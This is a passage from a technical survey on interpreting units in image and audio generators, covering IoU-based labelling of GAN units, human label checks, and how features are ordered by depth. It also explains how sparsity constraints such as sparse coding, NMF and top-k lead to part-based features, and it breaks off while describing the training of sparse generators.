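In a generator of dining rooms, one unit in layer 3 matched tables with an IoU of 0.34 over 1,000 images. In a generator of living rooms, a unit in layer 4 matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29. These matches are closer than the scores may suggest, since two equal-sized regions that overlap by half have an IoU of only 0.33. The tables also differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint, so the unit was not just matching one texture. In total, 31 of the 512 units in the dining-room layer matched tables or parts of tables, and 65 of the 512 in the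 living-room layer matched sofas.

The ordering by depth mentioned earlier, with objects and parts in layers 4 to 7 and materials, edges and colours from layer 10, comes from the living-room generator. The variety of objects was greatest in layers 4 to 6. Almost no units in the first convolutional layer matched an object, though two tended to match the ceiling. *On the Units of GANs*, a shorter account by Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), gives the image size as 256 by 256 pixels. If the 14 layers are split evenly across the seven grid sizes from 4 by 4 to 256 by 256, layer 4 has an 8 by 8 grid. Each cell then covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is too coarse to closely match anything thin, such as a lamp stand.

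The counts of matching units deserve more caution than the best examples. To count as matching a class, a unit needed an IoU above 0.05 and had to agree with the segmenter on more than 75 per cent of pixels. If an object covers a tenth of all pixels and a unit is active on an unrelated tenth, 1 per cent of pixels fall in both regions by chance and 19 per cent in at least one, so the IoU is 0.053. The two agree on 82 per cent of pixels, mostly because both are absent. The unit passes both tests although it is unrelated to the object. When the object and the unit each cover 1 per cent of pixels, the IoU expected by chance is only 0.005, so an IoU above 0.05 is much stronger evidence of a match.

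Each unit also receives the highest-scoring of about 1,700 possible labels, counting the halves, and the highest of so many scores will be above a typical one. Position also raises scores, because a unit active near the bottom of every image will overlap with floors.

As a bedroom generator trained, more units in layer 4 matched objects, they matched more kinds of object, and the average IoU rose. This is some evidence that the network learned these units. However, a Progressive GAN makes only small images early in training, so the segmenter also had less to recognise then.

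### When people label the same units

To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues asked online workers to describe all 512 units in layer 4 of a living-room generator. For each unit, five to nine people saw the images that activated it most, with the active patches highlighted, and described them in one or two words. For 201 units, at least half of the answers agreed on a single word. Of these units, 154 also had an automatic label with an IoU above 0.05. The human and automatic labels were the same word for 104 of the 154, and most of the rest were near misses, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "painting" for "picture". When other workers rated the automatic labels, a majority accepted the label for 149 of the 154 units.

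Agreement was good on the units that people could name. People gave no consistent word for the other 311 units, so the 149 accepted labels cover 29 per cent of the layer.

One of the five rejected labels was "ceiling", which the automatic method assigned based on 1,000 images. People called the unit "sofa" after seeing its top 20 images, where the highlighted patches were mostly sofas. Both labels can be fair descriptions. Suppose a unit's activation reaches 9 on a certain kind of sofa in 30 images and 5 on the ceiling in 600. The top 20 images will all show sofas, but with a threshold of 3, ceilings will make up most of the active area. A viewer who looked only at the top images would miss most of the unit's activity, while the automatic label leaves out the sofas that activate it most strongly.

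### What the score misses

For the remaining 47 of the 201 units, people agreed on a word but the segmenter gave no confident label. One of these units was active on letterboxing, the white bars at the top and bottom of some images, for which the segmenter had no class. A unit can therefore have a low IoU because its concept is missing from the segmenter's list. Newer segmenters accept any list of words, and La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, used one to label units in image classifiers. One unit was first labeled with terms such as "trade name" and "brand name", and the match improved when they added "shop window" and similar concepts to the list.

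The segmenter can also fail on poor images. Some units in an older bedroom generator received labels such as "sky" and "building". Bau and colleagues removed many of these labels by excluding units whose top images were statistically far from real photographs. Even on real photographs, the label depends on whether the regions come from human annotations or a segmenter. La Rosa and Gilpin found that, for the strongest activations, the two sources gave the same label only 56 per cent of the time.

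Their method also handles units with several meanings. It splits a unit's activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and finds the formula of up to three concepts with the highest IoU for each range, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". The sofa-and-ceiling unit could then have a different label for each range. However, allowing longer formulas can't lower the best score, so part of any improvement comes from having more formulas to try. A high score can also be uninformative. In one classifier, the weakest range had the highest average IoU, 0.21 against 0.08 for the strongest, but its formulas were often defaults such as "person", which the search returns when the activations match no particular concept.

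Thresholding loses information too, since an activation just above the threshold counts as much as one ten times higher. Oikarinen and colleagues tested units whose correct label was known and found that plain correlation with the unit's activation picked out the right label more reliably than IoU.

A more serious limit is that IoU is computed for one unit at a time. Suppose *s* is 1 on sofas and 0 elsewhere, and *n* is 3 on bright parts of the room and 0 elsewhere. One unit computes *s* + *n* and another computes *n*. The first takes the values 0, 1, 3 and 4, so any threshold that includes the dim sofas also includes every bright wall. The second is unrelated to sofas, so neither unit matches them well. But subtracting the second from the first gives *s* exactly, and the next convolution can do that with two weights.

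The lack of object units in the first convolutional layer therefore doesn't show that objects are undecided there. That layer's output contains everything the later layers need to make the image, apart from any random noise added on the way. The finding is that single units don't represent the objects separately. (To find out which units cause an object, Bau and colleagues went on to force units off and on.)

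### Features by depth in more recent work

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have looked for the same ordering with other methods. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, trained a DCGAN with 1,987 channels on faces and estimated how much each channel contributes to every pixel of 32 generated faces. They removed channels in many random orders and averaged the change each removal caused. Channels in the first layer contributed facial features, while those in later layers contributed edges and textures. The evidence is a set of pictures of three channels per layer, each normalised for display. They did not compare the contributions with a segmentation, so the result is less firm than the similar older one.

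Jimenez-Navarro, Masia and Serrano (2026), in *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering*, avoided the segmenter by making their own data. They rendered 10,080 pictures from every combination of 20 shapes, four kinds of lighting, seven levels of gloss, three painting styles and six colours, and trained a StyleGAN2 on them. For each of its 16 layers, they measured how much information the latent numbers fed to that layer carry about one factor when the others are known, and subtracted the amount that remained after shuffling the labels. Counting from the top, shape and lighting were in layers 0 to 5, gloss in layer 6, style in layer 8, and colour in layers 9 to 15. This measurement is much better controlled than a visual impression. But like the StyleGAN finding of Yang and colleagues, it gives the order in which the layers control these factors and doesn't describe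 what the feature maps contain.

The order may not carry over to diffusion models. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes image features that a separately trained sparse network extracted from a late layer of one such model. These features concern composition and setting rather than edges or textures. One traces the right-hand outline of the central object, and others are active on tiled bathrooms or city scenes. A diffusion model runs many times for each image, so its late layers may not have the same role as a GAN's last layers.

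The most detailed recent measurements come from audio models. McCallum and Grierson (2026), in *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders*, studied RAVE, a VAE whose convolutional decoder turns a compressed code into a waveform. They trained three copies of RAVE, one each on strings, drums and vocals, and recorded the activations of 28 convolutions in each decoder. They tested the decoders with excerpts from the three training sets and with artificial sine tones and pulse trains. The features they studied were pitch, tempo, brightness (the average frequency of the sound) and bandwidth (how widely its frequencies spread), and for each one they chose 500 sounds that covered its range evenly.

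They used three measures. The first was the strength of the rank correlation between a unit's activation and the feature, from 0 to 1. The second was the share of units whose correlation exceeded a chance level, which they set at the 95th percentile of correlations from 500 shuffles of the labels. The third was how well a regression on all the units in a layer predicted the feature for sounds not used to fit it.

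Where a feature appears most strongly in a decoder depends on whether one looks at single units or the whole layer. Prediction from the whole layer worked best in the middle of the decoder for all four features, but the average correlation of single units was highest towards the two ends for pitch, brightness and bandwidth, with no clear pattern for tempo. McCallum and Grierson suggest that the middle layers spread each feature over many units and that fewer units dominate near the output. In EnCodec, a decoder trained for general use, whole-layer prediction also worked best at intermediate depth.

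The correlations also depended on the test sounds. The average correlation for tempo was 0.76 on artificial pulses but 0.20 on recorded music, and for pitch it fell from 0.45 to 0.20. An artificial sound varies in only one property, so almost any unit that changes will correlate with that property.

On recorded music, 73 per cent of units had correlations above the chance level with at least three of the four features. The chance level was about 0.09, and a correlation of that size accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation, so many of these units may correlate only weakly with the features. Features such as brightness and bandwidth probably also rise and fall together in real music, in which case a unit that tracks one will also correlate with the other. McCallum and Grierson warn that a unit correlated with pitch may be tracking some other property of the sound, and they leave tests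 that switch units off to future work.

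## Why a sparsity constraint produces parts, and when it does not

A layer can hold all the information about sofas or pitch without a single unit that tracks them. The simplest possible generator shows why ordinary training does little to prevent this. It has one layer and no activation function:

$$x = Wz + \varepsilon$$

Here *x* is an image written as a list of pixel values, *z* is a list of coefficients (the code), and ε is independent noise with variance σ² in every pixel. Each column of *W* is a pattern the size of the image, and the columns form a dictionary.

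Suppose the coefficients are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, like the latent vector of a GAN. The images are then normally distributed too, with mean 0 and covariance $WW^\top + \sigma^2 I$. Now take any rotation matrix *R*, for which $RR^\top = I$, and use *WR* as the dictionary instead. The covariance becomes

$$(WR)(WR)^\top + \sigma^2 I = W R R^\top W^\top + \sigma^2 I = WW^\top + \sigma^2 I$$

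The mean and covariance determine a normal distribution, so the two dictionaries generate the same images with the same probabilities, and a researcher can't tell them apart by collecting more data. If two columns of *W* are an eye and a mouth, the matching columns of *WR* could be an eye plus a mouth and an eye minus a mouth. The random starting weights alone may determine which pair the researcher finds.

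Principal component analysis picks one dictionary by requiring the patterns to be at right angles and ordering them by the variance they explain. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) computed these patterns for small patches of photographs of natural scenes. Most of the patterns spread over the whole patch. Noise with the same balance of coarse and fine detail as the photographs, but no edges, gave patterns that looked identical. The patterns therefore do not depend on the edges in the scenes.

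The latent vector of a convolutional generator can be rotated freely. Rotating it and undoing the rotation in the dense layer's weights leaves the distribution of images unchanged, so the 100 individual entries of the AND-OR generator's latent vector have no meaning of their own. In later layers, rotating the channels before a ReLU changes which values the ReLU keeps. This fixes the axes but doesn't make them correspond to parts. For example, the earlier pair of units that revealed sofas only by subtraction would pass through a ReLU unchanged.

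### Penalising active patterns

Olshausen and Field kept the linear generator and changed the assumption about the code. With $w_i$ for column *i* of *W* and a fixed scale *c*, they minimise

$$E = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \Big(x - \sum_i z_i w_i\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{z_i}{c}\right)$$

The squared error measures how well the patterns rebuild the image, the sum over *S* penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. For *S*(*u*) they tried |*u*|, log(1 + *u*²) and −exp(−*u*²), with similar results. Among codes of equal Euclidean length, each function gives the smallest penalty to the codes with the fewest non-zero coefficients.

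*Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996) also interprets the penalty as an assumption about the data. Minimising *E* amounts to finding the most probable code when each coefficient independently follows a distribution that peaks at zero and has heavy tails. The penalty |*u*| corresponds to an exponential distribution on each side of zero, and log(1 + *u*²) to a Cauchy distribution. A Gaussian distribution corresponds to *S*(*u*) = *u*², which makes the total penalty the squared length of the code, and rotation doesn't change that length. With the other functions, the total also depends on the code's direction, so rotating the dictionary changes *E* and the data can be used to choose between rotations. Reordering the patterns, or flipping the sign of a pattern along with its coefficient, still leaves *E* unchanged.

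Training finds the best coefficients for each image while the dictionary is fixed. After every 100 images, it adjusts the patterns to reduce the remaining error. Olshausen and Field also rescaled the patterns to keep the variances of the coefficients equal. Without this, doubling a pattern and halving its coefficient would lower the penalty without changing the reconstructed image.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten landscape photographs, which they had filtered to balance coarse and fine detail. After about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns were small edges or bars, each with its own position, direction and scale.

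Their tests on artificial images show that the edges come from the photographs and that the sparsity penalty does not inherently favor small patterns. The dictionary learned single pixels when the images were built from a few single pixels, and whole gratings when they were built from gratings that cover the whole patch.

They also measured how peaked the coefficients were, using kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian on their scale. The kurtosis was 20 with the trained dictionary and 7 with random patterns and the same penalty. A sparse code is weak evidence of a meaningful dictionary, because the penalty makes the code fairly sparse even when the patterns are noise.

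### Two parts and their mixtures

Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be two parts, say an eye and a mouth, drawn as patterns of length 1 that share no pixels. The alternative is the rotated dictionary $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(e_1-e_2)/\sqrt2$. Both dictionaries rebuild every image exactly, so only the penalty can separate them:

| Image | Coefficients, parts | Coefficients, mixtures | Sum of squares, either | Sum of absolute values, parts | Sum of absolute values, mixtures |
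|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ alone | 1, 0 | 0.707, 0.707 | 1 | 1 | 1.414 |
| $e_1 + e_2$ | 1, 1 | 1.414, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.414 |

The sum of squares is the same for both dictionaries, as the rotation argument implies. The sum of absolute values is smaller for the parts dictionary when one part appears alone, and smaller for the mixtures dictionary when both parts appear together.

If a share *p* of images shows both parts at equal strength and the rest show one, the average penalty is 1 + *p* for the parts and 1.414 for the mixtures, so the parts have the lower penalty only when *p* is below 0.414. At a rotation θ between 0 degrees (the parts) and 45 degrees (the mixtures), the average penalty is (1 + *p*) cos θ + (1 − *p*) sin θ. This curve bulges upwards, so its lowest point is always at one end. Equal strength is the least favourable case for the parts. With an eye of strength 1 and a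 mouth of strength 0.3, the penalty is 1.3 for the parts and still 1.414 for the mixtures.

So the penalty produces separate patterns for features that vary separately. Almost every portrait has both an eye and a mouth, and if their strengths always matched, the penalty would favour a single pattern containing both. Variation in the details, such as a mouth that opens while the eyes stay the same, can separate them.

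Glasses are a harder case because nearly everyone would call them a separate part, but in a set of portraits they never appear without a face. Let $e_1$ be the face and $e_2$ the glasses, both at strength 1, with glasses in a share *p* of the images. The average sparsity penalty is 1 + *p* for a dictionary of "face" and "glasses", but only 1 + 0.414*p* for a dictionary of "face" and "face with glasses". The second is lower however rare glasses are, and it stays lower if they are fainter.

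A dictionary with more patterns than the data strictly need can also keep both the parts and their combination. If $e_1$, $e_2$ and $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$ are all available, the average sparsity penalty for the eye-and-mouth images is $1 + 0.414p$, less than with the parts alone. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) describes how such dictionaries use only the patterns necessary for each image. The same layer can therefore contain a unit for an eye and another for an eye with its eyebrow, without building either from the other.

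Top-k sparsity sets a budget instead of a price, which changes the result. With *k* = 2, the parts and the mixtures both rebuild every image perfectly, and nothing favours either. With *k* = 1, the parts lose one of the two parts in a share *p* of the images, a squared error of *p* on average. The mixtures lose half of the squared size of each single-part image, or (1 − *p*)/2. The parts then win only while *p* is below one third, and even there a compromise beats both. At *p* = 0.2 the parts have an error of 0.2 and the mixtures 0.4, but rotating the parts by about 13 degrees reduces the error to 0.15. Each pattern then contains a faint trace of the other part. (A generator computes its activations from the latent vector and doesn't search for the best code, so its numbers would differ.)

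### What non-negativity adds

Non-negative matrix factorisation also writes images as *Wz*, but allows no negative numbers in the patterns or the coefficients, so patterns can only add to one another. In the two-part example, this rules out $(e_1-e_2)/\sqrt2$. If some images show only an eye, no pattern used for them can contain any of the mouth, because nothing could subtract it. The share *p* no longer matters, provided each part sometimes appears alone.

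If the parts never appear alone, non-negativity may not be enough to recover them. Suppose every image contains both parts, each with a strength between 1 and 2. The patterns $e_1 + \tfrac12 e_2$ and $\tfrac12 e_1 + e_2$ then rebuild all the images without negative coefficients, just as $e_1$ and $e_2$ do. *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (Donoho and Stodden, 2003) shows more generally that many different factorisations fit the data if every pixel in every image is at least slightly above zero.

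They also prove that the true patterns are the only solution, apart from order and scale, under three conditions:

1. Each image is a non-negative sum of the patterns, where a pattern is one part in one position.
2. Each pattern has a pixel that it alone lights up.
3. The data contain every combination of parts and positions.

To test this, Donoho and Stodden made 256 small images of a swimmer with a fixed torso and four limbs, each limb in one of four positions. The algorithm recovered all 16 limb positions, but it represented each limb, which a person would call a single part, as four separate parts. In the terms of the AND-OR model, it found the options under each OR but did not group them as versions of the same limb.

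The torso violated the conditions because it never changed, and traces of it appeared in several limb patterns. Every image contains exactly one position of each limb, so adding the torso to all four positions of one limb rebuilds the images perfectly, as does spreading it thinly over all 16 patterns. The same thing could happen in a generator of aligned faces, where skin in the middle of the image is always present and the data don't determine which pattern it belongs to.

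On real images, the results depend on the dataset. Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, repeated the method on one collection of well-aligned faces and got patterns showing eyes, noses and mouths. On a collection of less closely aligned faces, the patterns covered the whole face. On patches of natural scenes, they were round blobs instead of edges.

A generator with ReLUs satisfies only half of this constraint. Its activations can't be negative, but its kernel weights can, so a projected pattern can subtract from the image.

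### Activations, weights or latent vectors

Hoyer then made sparsity an explicit constraint, using a score for any list of *n* numbers:

$$\text{sparseness}(v) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \sum|v_i| \,/ \sqrt{\sum v_i^2}}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

Hoyer's sparsity score is 0 if all the numbers in a list are equal in size and 1 if only one is non-zero. A list of 100 numbers with ten equal entries and 90 zeros scores 0.76. Hoyer's method can hold this score at a chosen value for the patterns, so that each covers few pixels, or for the coefficients, so that each pattern is active in few images.

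On the aligned faces, the result depended on whether the patterns or the coefficients were made sparse. Setting the sparseness of the patterns to 0.8 produced facial parts. Setting the sparseness of the coefficients to 0.8 and leaving the patterns unconstrained produced whole faces, because each active pattern had to account for more of the image. On the loosely aligned faces, the patterns changed from whole faces to local parts when their sparseness was raised from 0.5 to 0.75. But on natural patches, sparse coefficients alone turned the blobs into edges.

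Sparse activations do not always produce parts. Xing and colleagues constrain the activations in their generators but leave the weights free, and the convolutional architecture probably supplies much of the missing constraint. An activation in the AND-OR generator's 16 by 16 grid affects too few pixels to draw a whole face, whatever the value of *k*, but nothing prevents an activation in the 4 by 4 grid from acting as a whole-face template.

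"Sparse" can refer to three different things in a generator:

| Sparse quantity | What is mostly zero | What it makes easier |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | The values in a layer's feature maps, with a different selection for each image | Listing the few patterns that make up one image |
| Weights | The connections from a unit to the layer below, the same for every image | Seeing what a unit can affect, and tracing paths |
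| Latent vectors | The random numbers at the input, with a different selection for each image | Changing one property through one input |

A network can have any of these kinds of sparsity without the others. The generators of Xing and colleagues have sparse activations, but their latent vectors are ordinary Gaussian vectors with every entry in use.

"Sparsity" also has another meaning for latent vectors. In *Sparsity in Variational Autoencoders*, Asperti (2018) trained VAEs with 16 latent numbers on handwritten digits. In a network of dense layers, the encoder left eight numbers close to zero for every image, and in a convolutional network it left three. Replacing the eight with zeros made no visible difference to the generated digits. Asperti calls this sparsity and attributes it to the part of VAE training that keeps latent vectors close to a normal distribution. But the same numbers are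 unused for every image and the rest are always used, so the result is a shorter dense vector. The rotation argument still applies to this vector when its numbers are sampled to generate images.

### When a nonlinear decoder has only one solution

A nonlinear generator can have even more freedom than a linear one, because its early layers can undo a rotation or a more complicated scrambling of the code. A model is identifiable if unlimited data would reveal its true parameters. Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, prove a slightly weaker form of identifiability for a decoder with sparse connections. Their result allows the latent factors to be reordered and each to be stretched or bent separately, but not mixed.

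In their model, measurement *j* of a sample is

$$x_j = f(m_j \odot z)_j + \text{noise}$$

where *f* is a neural network, *z* contains the factors, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The mask $m_j$ is mostly zeros and determines which factors can affect measurement *j*. The proof requires three things:

1. Every factor has at least two anchors, which are measurements that depend on it alone and in the same way. In a collection of news articles, the anchors of a topic would be words that occur only with that topic.
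2. The decoder's weights make two anchors of the same factor vary together more closely than an anchor and any other measurement.
3. Each factor varies more than it covaries with any other. If every article about sport also discussed politics, and the reverse, this would fail and the data could not separate the two topics.

Anchors can then be identified from the covariance of the data, and the factors can be recovered from the anchors even if the factors aren't independent. Anchors play a similar role to the pixel that only one pattern lights up in Donoho and Stodden's conditions.

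Moran and colleagues tested this on artificial data with seven measurements and two factors with a correlation of 0.6. Their model, which allowed up to five factors, switched off three and recovered the two real ones, while an ordinary VAE recovered only one well. In further tests, recovery worsened as the correlation rose above 0.4. They also tried a VAE with a sparse latent vector, which did worse than the ordinary one. They attribute this to a mismatch with the data, in which the connections were sparse but the factors were not.

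The theorem gives little direct support for claims about image generators. A mask ties each factor to the same measurements in every sample, and Moran and colleagues note that this doesn't suit images, where a given pixel can show different things from one image to the next. Closely aligned faces might roughly meet the condition, but living rooms don't, because a sofa can appear anywhere in the picture. The theorem also concerns sparse weights, so it doesn't cover a generator whose only constraint is top-k activations. It describes the best solution for unlimited data and doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

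### Setting the amount of sparsity

In the two-part example, parts and mixtures were equally good when the limit was two activations. A loose limit can also produce fragments. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) trained networks with 1,000 hidden units to reconstruct handwritten digits. The features were very local when *k* = 100 activations were allowed, but became longer strokes at *k* = 40, where each feature had to account for more of the digit. Whether the fragments or the strokes are the "parts" of a digit depends on what a person has in mind, and we can't decide between them from the reconstruction error.

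*Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014) distinguishes two ways of making activations sparser in a convolutional network. One keeps only the largest activation in each feature map, so every kernel still contributes to every image, and the network learns small local patterns that are useful everywhere. The other keeps only the strongest few per cent of each kernel's activations across a batch of, say, 100 images. This gave rarer features that were better for classification, but too much of this sparsity made the features so rare and varied that they no longer divided the images into parts, a failure similar to Hoyer's whole faces.

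Sparsity within each image also differs from sparsity of each unit over many images. In a layer of ten units where only one is active per image, each unit could be active for a tenth of the images, giving a dictionary of ten patterns. But the same unit could also be active for every image, which would leave each image just as sparse while the dictionary had one pattern and nine unused units. *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders learn Sparse Representation?* (2015) therefore measures the share of samples in which each unit is active, and separately tracks dead units, which are inactive for all samples.

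Top-k can prevent a dead unit from recovering. Training adjusts a unit's weights according to its effect on the output, and a unit outside the top *k* has no effect. Its weights therefore stay the same, and it will recover only if changes elsewhere in the network bring it back into the top *k*. In the sparse-coding paper, Xing and colleagues select the largest activations across a whole layer, so a unit whose values are generally small could be excluded everywhere. The batch method in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* avoids this by comparing each kernel's activations only with one another, so that every kernel is active for some image in each batch.

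Unused features are still a problem in recent work. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite another network's activations as a few active features. It treats a feature as dead if it has not been among the *k* most active for five million inputs, and adds a training term that uses the strongest dead features to revive them. Reviving them took much longer with smaller *k*, and some of the sparsest autoencoders never came to use all their features.

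A dead unit in a generator keeps the kernel it had when it stopped being active, which may be close to random noise. That kernel appears in a plot of all the kernels but never in a projected pattern, because projections start from active units. A figure showing clear parts should therefore include the number of units in the layer and the share of images in which each one is active.

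## Training a generator with sparse activations

Olshausen and Field learned a single layer of patterns. To learn parts and whole objects as well, researchers had to stack several sparse layers, which they at first trained one at a time. They trained the layer nearest the pixels, froze its kernels, and used its activations as the data for the next layer. They numbered the layers in these early networks from the pixels upward.

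### Convolutional deep belief networks

Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009) built a stack of this kind in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*. Each layer is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a model that gives a probability to every combination of an image *v* and a set of on-or-off activations *h*:

$$P(v,h) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_k \sum_{i,j} h^k_{ij}\, I^k_{ij} + c\sum_{i,j} v_{ij}\Big), \qquad I^k_{ij} = b_k + (W^k \star v)_{ij}$$

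Here $W^k$ is the kernel of unit *k*, $b_k$ is its bias, and *c* is a bias shared by all pixels. The input $I^k_{ij}$ is large where the image around position *i*, *j* resembles the kernel. (For real-valued pixels, a further term stops the values from growing without limit.)

Training raises the probability the model assigns to the training images, using an approximate gradient because the exact one takes too long to compute. A second term pushes each unit's average activation towards a small constant, so that each unit is rarely active across many images. When Lee and colleagues removed this term, the first layer did not learn oriented edges.

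Between layers comes a pooling step. It divides each feature map into small blocks, usually 2 by 2, and allows at most one activation in a block to be on. A pooling unit is on if any activation in its block is on, and the next layer receives only the pooling units. A block of four therefore has five possible states, and the probability that a given activation is on is

$$P(h_{ij}=1 \mid v) = \frac{\exp(I_{ij})}{1 + \sum_{\text{block}} \exp(I)}$$

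With inputs of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the four units turn on with probabilities 0.56, 0.21, 0.08 and 0.08, and the whole block stays off with probability 0.08. The layer above receives a signal that the feature is present in the block, without its position.

When trained on photographs of natural scenes, the 24 first-layer kernels became edges at various orientations. Many of the 100 second-layer units responded to contours, corners, angles and surface boundaries. Lee and colleagues then trained two new layers above a first layer learned from natural scenes, using up to 100 pictures of a single category, such as faces, cars, elephants or chairs. The second layer's patterns looked like parts of the object, and the third layer's like larger combinations of those parts.

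They also measured how specific the features were. They trained separate networks on faces, motorbikes and cars, and tested whether individual features could distinguish their own network's category from the other two. For each feature they computed the area under the precision-recall curve. For a feature from the face network, this area is 1 if every face activates the feature more strongly than any motorbike or car does. The area is about one third for a feature that doesn't distinguish the categories, if the three are equally common.

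| Category | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Motorbikes | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Cars | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The large rise from the first layer to the second could be due to training data rather than depth, because the first layer was trained on natural scenes and the upper two on the category under test. The comparison between the second and third layers is fairer because both were trained on the same pictures, though units in the third layer also respond to a larger area of the image. A feature can also be specific to faces without matching any part of a face, since one that is active only on whole faces would score 1.

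Another experiment gives evidence on whether upper units act through lower ones. Lee and colleagues blanked out the left half of face pictures that the network had not trained on. As a control, they passed each picture upward once, and the second layer hardly responded on the blank side. They then repeatedly resampled each layer's activations given the layers above and below, so that the layers could influence one another. This time the third layer, which had detected a face from the visible half, activated second-layer part units in the blank half.

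The pooling formula shows how this can happen. Over a blank area, the kernels contribute nothing and only the bias remains. If the bias is −3, a block of four units is on with probability 0.17. A signal of +3 from the layer above raises each unit's input to 0 and the probability to 0.8. This comes closer to showing composition than a plot of kernels could, because the face unit works by switching on part units. However, the evidence consists of selected pictures, without a quantitative score.

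### Deconvolutional networks

A restricted Boltzmann machine uses the same kernels to detect features and to draw them. Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues kept only the drawing half in *Deconvolutional Networks* (2010). For an image with colour channels $y_c$, feature maps $z_k$ and kernels $f_{k,c}$, one layer minimises

$$C = \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_c \Big\| \sum_k z_k * f_{k,c} - y_c \Big\|^2 + \sum_k |z_k|^p$$

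where $|z_k|^p$ adds up the sizes of all the activations in a map, each raised to the power *p*, which is usually 1. This is the objective of Olshausen and Field with convolution added, except that λ now multiplies the error, so a larger λ means less sparsity. Training alternates between the feature maps and the kernels in the same way. The next layer treats these feature maps as its image.

The network has no pooling or activation function between layers, so passing an activation down to the pixels is a linear operation, and each unit has a single fixed pattern, whatever the image. With 7-by-7 kernels, the patterns are 7, 13 and 19 pixels wide in the first, second and third layers. The training images were 100 pixels wide and showed either fruit and vegetables or city streets.

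The first layer learned edges, mostly vertical and horizontal ones for the city pictures. The second learned corners, T-junctions and curves, and the third learned boxes, blobs, gratings and parallel lines. None of the layers learned objects, few of which would have fitted into 19 pixels.

Zeiler and colleagues fixed the connections between layers in advance. Of the 45 units in the second layer, 36 connect to two of the nine first-layer units, and the other nine connect to one. Each of the 150 units in the third layer connects to a random pair of second-layer units. A third-layer pattern can therefore contain at most four kinds of first-layer stroke. This makes the hierarchy very easy to read, but the design, rather than training, limits each unit to a few components.

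Sparsity alone did not produce the junctions. Zeiler and colleagues compared their model with an existing method that computes a sparse code for each small image patch separately. That method's first layer also learned edges, but its second layer learned little more than larger edges. They attributed this to the code changing abruptly as the patch window slides across an edge, which leaves the next layer no steady arrangement to learn. In the convolutional version, the feature maps change smoothly.

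The learned features were also tested on denoising and object recognition. On noisy images, the first layer raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 13.84 to 16.31 decibels, and the second raised it to 18.01. On Caltech-101, with 30 training images per category, first-layer features gave 65.8 per cent accuracy, second-layer features gave 65.5, and both together gave 66.9. The second layer's corners and junctions were real structure in the images, but by themselves they were no better than the first layer's edges for telling objects apart.

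### Whole objects and the switches that draw them

The next version, described in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning* (Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus, 2011), did produce objects. Each layer now minimises the error in reconstructing the image itself instead of the feature maps of the layer below. The model also adds max-pooling, which keeps the largest activation in each block and records its position in a "switch". The blocks span neighbouring channels as well as positions, so the switch also records which channel that activation came from.

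To draw an image from layer *l*, the network alternates between convolving with the kernels *F* and using the switches to put each value back in its recorded place, an operation written $U_s$:

$$\hat{y} = F_1 U_{s_1} F_2 U_{s_2} \cdots F_l\, z_l$$

This mapping is linear when the switches are fixed. Fixing the stored masks in a ReLU generator has the same effect. Both the switches and the masks differ from image to image.

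Zeiler and colleagues trained the network on 3,060 images of 150 by 150 pixels. Its four layers had patterns up to 7, 21, 63 and 189 pixels wide. For each unit, they took the strongest activation in the training set and projected it to the pixels. They saw edges in the first layer, junctions and curves in the second, more complex arrangements in the third, and nearly complete objects in the fourth.

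The fourth-layer pictures depend a lot on the switches. In one figure, activations of the same fourth-layer unit produce two faces, two cougars, a sunflower and a schooner, each using the switches from its own image. The unit therefore can't be a face unit in any ordinary sense. Whether a picture shows a face or a ship must depend largely on the switches, which the network computed from a photograph of that face or ship.

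An ablation in the same paper supports this reading. Zeiler and colleagues rebuilt images with altered switches. When they kept the record of which unit was strongest but discarded its position, the images blurred or jittered. When they discarded both, the objects became severely deformed and recognition accuracy fell sharply. A generator that starts from random numbers has no photograph to take its switches from, so the upper layers would have to supply them.

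Recognition on Caltech-101 was somewhat better with the upper layer. The conference submission reports 67.8 per cent for the first layer, 69.8 for the fourth and 71.0 for both. Relaxing the sparsity on new images by raising λ, with the kernels unchanged, improved both recognition and reconstruction, up to about three times the value used in training. The level of sparsity that helped the network learn its kernels was too high for applying them to new images.

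### Training every layer at once

None of these networks was good at producing new images. A sparse model needs a rule for choosing which activations occur together, and the simplest is to turn each one on or off at random, independently of the others. With a dictionary of facial parts, that rule gives some faces three noses and others none. Xing and colleagues point out in the sparse-coding paper that independent choices hardly ever give realistic images. But a better rule would make it harder to find the active coefficients for a given training image.

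They avoid both problems by leaving the latent vector dense and Gaussian. The generator's own layers compute the coefficients, and a top-k step keeps only the k largest. The latent vector and the weights therefore determine which units are active, so this choice needs no separate model. Fitting a training image requires finding only its latent vector, which has 100 numbers in the AND-OR generator.

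Training uses the alternating back-propagation method of Han, Lu and colleagues. For a training image *Y* and a generator *g*, the method repeatedly adjusts the latent vector *Z*:

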